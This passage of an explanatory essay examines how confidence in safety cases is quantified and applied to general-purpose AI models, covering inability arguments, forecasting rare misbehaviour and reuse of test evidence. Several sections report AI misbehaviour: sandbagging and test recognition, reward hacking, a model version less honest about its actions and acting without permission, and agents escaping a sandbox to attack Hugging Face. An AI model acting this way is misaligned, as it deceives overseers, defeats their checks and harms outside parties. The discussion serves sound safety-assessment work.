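Bloomfield and Rushby say that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect this method. The weighted average solves the problem of merged hazards, as long as the merged hazard keeps the combined weight of the originals, but it can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 21 hazards have equal weight, and the assessor is 95% confident that the team has controlled each of the first 20 but only 5% confident about the last. The average is 91%, although the probability that the team has controlled all 21 cannot exceed 5%. The 91% is better understood as the share of the risk that the team has dealt with. The earlier check for soundness, which depends on human judgement, protects against this mistake.

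### A safety case for frontier AI

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the earlier version of these calculations to a safety case for an advanced general-purpose model in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. The top claim was that deploying the model would not pose an unacceptable cyber risk, because the model lacked the ability to cause that harm. For a fragment of the argument with seven components, they needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. They expect this to be very hard, especially when assessors have to judge future events, and harder still for a complete case.

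One part of the case claimed that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Meeting that deadline required several activities to finish on time, with no delay between them. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss this example under their new method and conclude that the older calculation is right for it, so the new formulas do not remove the difficulty.

To estimate the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see each other's reasoning and then revise their answers. They used only language models as experts, which makes the process easier to repeat and leaves a record of the reasoning. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and models that make some of the same errors may all agree on it.

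Barrett and colleagues suggest ways to make the assessment more useful even if the final probability is unreliable. They recommend that developers choose which defeaters to investigate first based on how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the argument's logic and reduce confidence, and how much work it would take to resolve. They also recommend that people outside the company look for flaws in the case, and that executives see the remaining doubts in a diagram where possible, because many have little technical background.

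Researchers also interviewed 19 people who work with assurance cases. Thirteen had negative views of numerical methods, one had a positive view, and five had no opinion or gave an unclear answer. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them. The interviewees more often gained confidence from peer review, checklists and searching for defeaters. Those methods give a team specific objections to answer, though the interviews don't show that they predict safety better.

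### When the figure is useful

A calculation can help a team find the weakest part of its argument. Suppose the hospital's top claim depends on ten claims. The assessor has 99% confidence in nine of them and 80% in the tenth, that the test recordings represent the campus. The doubts add up to 29%. Halving the doubt about the nine strong claims would reduce the total to 24.5%, but raising confidence in the tenth claim to 95% would reduce it to 14%. The exact inputs matter little here, because the tenth claim would still be the best one to work on if the assessor's confidence in it were 70% or 90%. *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on Assurance 2.0, recommends using probabilistic doubt to track the weak and strong parts of an argument and to compare arguments, but not to make the overall decision.

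Adding up the doubts also gives an upper limit on the total doubt, without assuming independence. If ten necessary claims have doubts of 0.2% each, the total cannot exceed 2%. This limit is only as good as the assessor's estimates, and it doesn't include anything the argument left out, such as the danger to a person behind the parked van if nobody thought of it.

The hospital therefore shouldn't set a rule such as "start the service if confidence is above 90%". A team could meet the threshold by combining several claims into one or by choosing a formula that gives a higher figure. Nobody has yet shown that systems with a calculated confidence of 90% turn out to be safe nine times in ten.

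When engineers can measure the property that matters, they can put the probability into the claim itself. Denney, Pai and Habli had earlier proposed a network that mirrored the structure of a safety argument, one of the nine methods for which Graydon and Holloway found a counterexample. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) uses the argument mainly to decide what to measure. Its example is an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centreline of a runway. The paper estimates the network's error and the probability that the aircraft stays within a permitted distance of the line, along with the uncertainty in those estimates.

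The hospital could do the same with its detector's miss rate. The director would then see the measured rate, the statistical confidence in it, and a separate list of doubts about the measurement, such as whether the recordings were representative and whether reviewers overlooked some misses.

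## Whether the techniques extend to general-purpose models

The hospital's director can ask for a measured miss rate because the shuttle's detector has one job. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, may summarise medical notes for one user and write software for another, and a failure looks different in each case.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a safety case is harder to write for a general-purpose model. Developers find out what the model can do after they train it, instead of specifying it beforehand. The instructions and tools people give the model can change its behaviour. And if a hospital builds a service on a company's model, the company may, without telling anyone, replace the version the hospital tested.

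The operational profile also changes over time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive OpenAI models. The rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more while one model was deployed than it changed when the next was released. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions. Users can also change the profile by giving a more capable model new tasks.

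### The inability argument

For the most dangerous uses, developers have mostly relied on the claim that their models are not capable enough to cause serious harm. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) turn this claim into an explicit argument about cyberattacks, using the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation. Their argument needs no operational profile, because if a model cannot help with an attack even without safeguards, it doesn't matter how often people ask it to.

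The top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues leave "unacceptable" without a number, because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a numerical level of risk. The argument then proceeds as follows:

1. The developer divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can test for a novel attack in advance, so the developer shows that it watches for them, will revise the case if one appears, and can take the model offline quickly.
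2. For conventional attacks, the developer lists scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target, and examines the least demanding ones. In the worked example, the model helps a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
3. The developer replaces each scenario with tasks that it can test. These are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them.
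4. Experiments or expert estimates establish how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same challenges without the model.
5. The developer shows that the model, working alone or with a person, stays below the apprentice's score.
6. The developer shows that the testers brought out the model's full ability. They must rule out weak effort on their own part and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

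Goemans and colleagues attach defeaters throughout their argument. A novel attack could cause damage before anyone notices, and a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a profitable model. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot withdraw the model at all. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the list of scenarios may be incomplete. Testers under commercial pressure may choose challenges that the model does badly on.

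Failure on easy scenarios also looks like weak evidence that a model will fail hard ones. Language models have more uneven abilities than people do. A person who cannot do beginners' exercises will not be able to do expert ones, but a model might get stuck on a simple web page and still find a subtle flaw in a long program.

Test results also depend on the number of attempts. Suppose a model solves a challenge on one attempt in a hundred. Testers who let it try ten times have a 90% chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who lets it try 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. Anyone who claims that the model "cannot" solve the challenge should therefore state how many attempts the claim covers.

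Goemans and colleagues call their template a proof of concept and assume some claims without evidence, including that weak effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test might understate a model's ability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument but does not claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound.

### When a model outgrows the argument

An inability argument works only while the model lacks the dangerous capability. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported preliminary evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety rules. A developer cannot repair an inability argument for such a model by adding evidence, because the claim of inability may be false.

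The developer then has to argue that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model would behave well even though it could do harm. Both arguments are more difficult. The developer has to consider what attackers will try against the safeguards, or show that the model's good behaviour would hold in situations that nobody tested.

The argument can also stop being valid even if the developer hasn't changed the model, because other people may develop better software tools or further training after its release that greatly improve its performance. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting cautious pass marks and continuing to monitor public rankings of AI agents. A developer should also repeat the tests when better tools appear, even if it hasn't released a new model.

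One of the template's premises is now less certain. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely that current models could deliberately underperform, or sandbag. In September 2026, OpenAI advised developers to track whether their models recognise tests, and to set thresholds that block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. A model has to recognise tests before it can underperform only on them, though recognising a test is not itself sandbagging.

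### Reusing evidence from an earlier version

New versions appear so often that developers are tempted to argue by comparison. Lee and colleagues, who work mainly at Australia's national science agency, reviewed 112 studies and built a set of templates for AI safety cases. They illustrate the templates with patterns for four situations:

- developers discover a model's abilities through testing
- assessors compare a system with an existing one because nobody has an answer key
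- a system keeps changing after release
- a decision depends on whether a measurement crosses a threshold.

Lee and colleagues' case study, an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts, shows why comparison is attractive. Nobody has a list of correct decisions, but an assessor can check whether the system does worse than the existing process. The comparison supports a claim of acceptable safety only if the existing process was acceptable, and they point out that the existing process has often never been formally certified. They also found arguments that relied on a comparison without setting an explicit threshold.

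Comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a gradual decline. If each comparison is too imprecise to detect a 10% rise in the rate of harmful answers, ten updates could each raise the rate by 10% and still pass, leaving it at 2.6 times its original value. A developer can avoid this by also comparing every version with a fixed reference version. For systems that keep changing, Lee and colleagues want safety cases to link claims to particular versions and to live measurements, so that a change prompts the team to renew the evidence.

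System cards, the documents in which developers report a new model's safety tests, already contain comparisons of this kind. OpenAI collects prompts from real use that made earlier models misbehave, and tries them on each new model. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI checked how well these tests predicted what happened after release. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the tests predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. One likely reason is that old prompts can show whether a model repeats its predecessor's mistakes but are poor at revealing new ones.

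Williams and colleagues propose reusing the previous model's ordinary conversations instead. They take a random sample, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another language model then counts the misbehaviour in these replies. On the same behaviours, this method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from real use, although they had improved the method after the model's release. The forecasts were not clearly better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. They were more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds, but not on average. The method was more useful for the 11 behaviours that changed substantially, where it was more accurate than that assumption for 8.

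The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training through an unintended shortcut. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors arose because the test did not faithfully reproduce the conditions of real use, such as the tools available to the model. With a perfect reproduction, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The same automated judge graded the forecasts and the real conversations, so both would miss any kind of misbehaviour it cannot detect.

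A new version can also be clearly worse. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI found by testing the new version that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission.

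The table sets out what each way of reusing evidence assumes.

| What the developer carries over | What must be true |
|---|---|
| A low score on tests of dangerous ability | The new version is no more capable, and nobody has better tools for using it |
| The earlier rate of misbehaviour | Neither the new training nor a change in use has affected it |
| Prompts that made earlier versions misbehave | The new version fails in similar ways |
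| Conversations with the earlier version | People will make similar requests, the tools work as they do in service, and the judge recognises the misbehaviour |
| A safeguard that contained the earlier version | The new version is no better at getting round it |

### Forecasting behaviour that is too rare to observe

If Williams and colleagues replay 100,000 conversations without seeing a certain behaviour, the failure-free test rule gives 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than 3 replies per 100,000. A behaviour that occurs once in ten million replies would probably not appear in such a test, but it would still occur about 100 times in a billion replies. People send language models billions of queries a day.

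Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such events from much smaller tests. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so each query has some probability p of producing the behaviour, even if the model almost always refuses. Jones and colleagues measure p for each test query and convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

They then plot the ten highest scores against how rare such scores are, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries. If p is the riskiest query's chance of producing the behaviour, the line implies that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has one chance in 10⁸ of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one chance in 10⁴. The exponent has halved, so the method predicts that it will halve again with each tenfold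 increase, giving one chance in 10² for the riskiest query in 10,000 and one in 10 for the riskiest in 100,000. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some were much further off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

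These tests mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment with complete answers, the method predicted whether the riskiest query would produce the behaviour more than half the time, and 75% of these predictions were correct. Jones and colleagues extrapolated to at most about a thousand times as many queries, always of the same kind, but attackers will change their queries when the first ones fail.

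Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that checking one answer per request can miss many requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. False alarms may account for some of the increase, because an automated judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless.

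Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid sampling so many answers. They alter the model's internal signals so that it gives harmful answers more readily, then reduce each answer's weight to match its probability in the original model. If an answer is a thousand times more likely from the altered model, it counts as a thousandth of an answer. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeated questioning. They also found that innocuous rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording gives little assurance about another.

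Outsiders usually cannot alter a company's model in this way. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) requires only the model's replies. It estimates the probability of a rare behaviour, such as extremely long output, through a series of less extreme ones. If a tenth of prompts pass the first level, a tenth of those pass the second, a tenth of those pass the third, and 40% of those reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.4, or 4 in 10,000. The method generates prompts from random points in another model's representation of words, so the estimates can be used to compare models under the same conditions but do not predict rates in service.

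All three methods give a best estimate rather than a cautious bound, which conservative Bayesian inference provides. They can help a developer decide which behaviour to guard against first, but a claim that a catastrophic behaviour is rare enough needs stronger support, particularly when the forecast could be wrong by a factor of 50.

### Models that recognise a test

The shuttle's detector processes test images and road images the same way, but a language model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. This undermines every method that uses test results to predict how a system will behave in use.

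Suppose a model misbehaves in one task in a hundred when it takes the task to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, only about 30 in a set of 300 can reveal the misbehaviour, and the model has a 74% chance of passing them all. If it does, an assessor who counts all 300 would be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1% of real tasks, but the 30 informative tests support an upper limit of only about 10% with the same confidence. More tests of the same kind help slowly, because the model recognises most of those too.

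Williams and colleagues make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real conversations. Models suspected a test in these simulations about as often as in ordinary use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. This is encouraging for tests of everyday misbehaviour. But past conversations contain few of the most dangerous situations, such as an opportunity to sabotage a power station. Developers have to invent those, and a model may find an invented situation easier to recognise as a test. Developers also cannot assume that a model will state its suspicion in its written reasoning.

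### A sandbox that did not hold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to isolate them by limiting what they could reach, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this incident that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

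Reusing a sandbox for a stronger model resembles reusing Ariane 4's software on Ariane 5. Years without an escape are evidence that the sandbox can contain the models it has held, but much weaker evidence that it can contain a model able to find weaknesses those models could not. An argument that a test is harmless because the model has no internet access therefore needs new evidence whenever the model becomes more capable.

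Help Net Security reported that OpenAI responded with stronger isolation, tighter network restrictions and more monitoring. The company expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. After this work had begun, another agent found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to the report that thezvi quotes. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is a demanding test, but it cannot show that the sandbox will contain a stronger model still in training.

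OpenAI has also begun to apply safety cases to training itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage that rewards a model for successful attempts. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines include cleaning training data, keeping tamper-proof records and automatically pausing a run after a serious alert. The Indian Express notes that they do not cover deployment.

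A case for a training run must account for a model that changes while the case is in force. OpenAI therefore relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own good behaviour once people use it. In its November 2026 account, OpenAI adds that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release.

### Assuring the model or the application

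Supporters of safety cases for general-purpose models accept that the evidence is incomplete, but developers have to decide now whether to train and release these models. Goemans and colleagues argue that even an imperfect case makes the reasoning more rigorous and helps people see exactly where they disagree. Developers also have legal reasons to assess the model itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under a Californian law on frontier AI and the European Union's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

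Other researchers would rather assure particular applications. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses the usual definition of a safety case, which ties it to a stated use, so the claim "this model is safe" is incomplete without one. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that engineers should not make a general-purpose model the trusted core of a vehicle or robot. They would have the model produce explicit descriptions and proposals that other components can check, with a verified controller ready to take over. Their paper is a research agenda, and they acknowledge that errors in perception can still carry into the descriptions.

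The hospital could follow this approach if it wanted passengers to tell the shuttle where to go. A language model would turn each spoken request into one of six stop names. A conventional program would reject any other output and ask the passenger to confirm the stop. The model would have no access to the speed or brakes, so a wrong output could still delay a patient but could not cause a collision. The hospital could also replace the model, and its evidence about collisions would still apply.

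This works because the application has only six acceptable outputs. An agent that writes and runs software has no such list, so engineers have much less to check its output against. Safety cases for applications also leave out misuse, because attackers choose their own application and do not write a safety case for it. A developer about to release a general-purpose model therefore still needs a claim about the model itself. An inability claim can serve for a specific model version, attacker and set of tools. A claim that the model will behave well everywhere is much harder to defend with present methods.

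Developers could make claims about behaviour easier to judge by publishing forecasts before each release and checking them afterwards. Williams and colleagues have started doing this for their own company's models. They also found that forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, were weaker but still informative, so outside researchers could make and publish their own forecasts.
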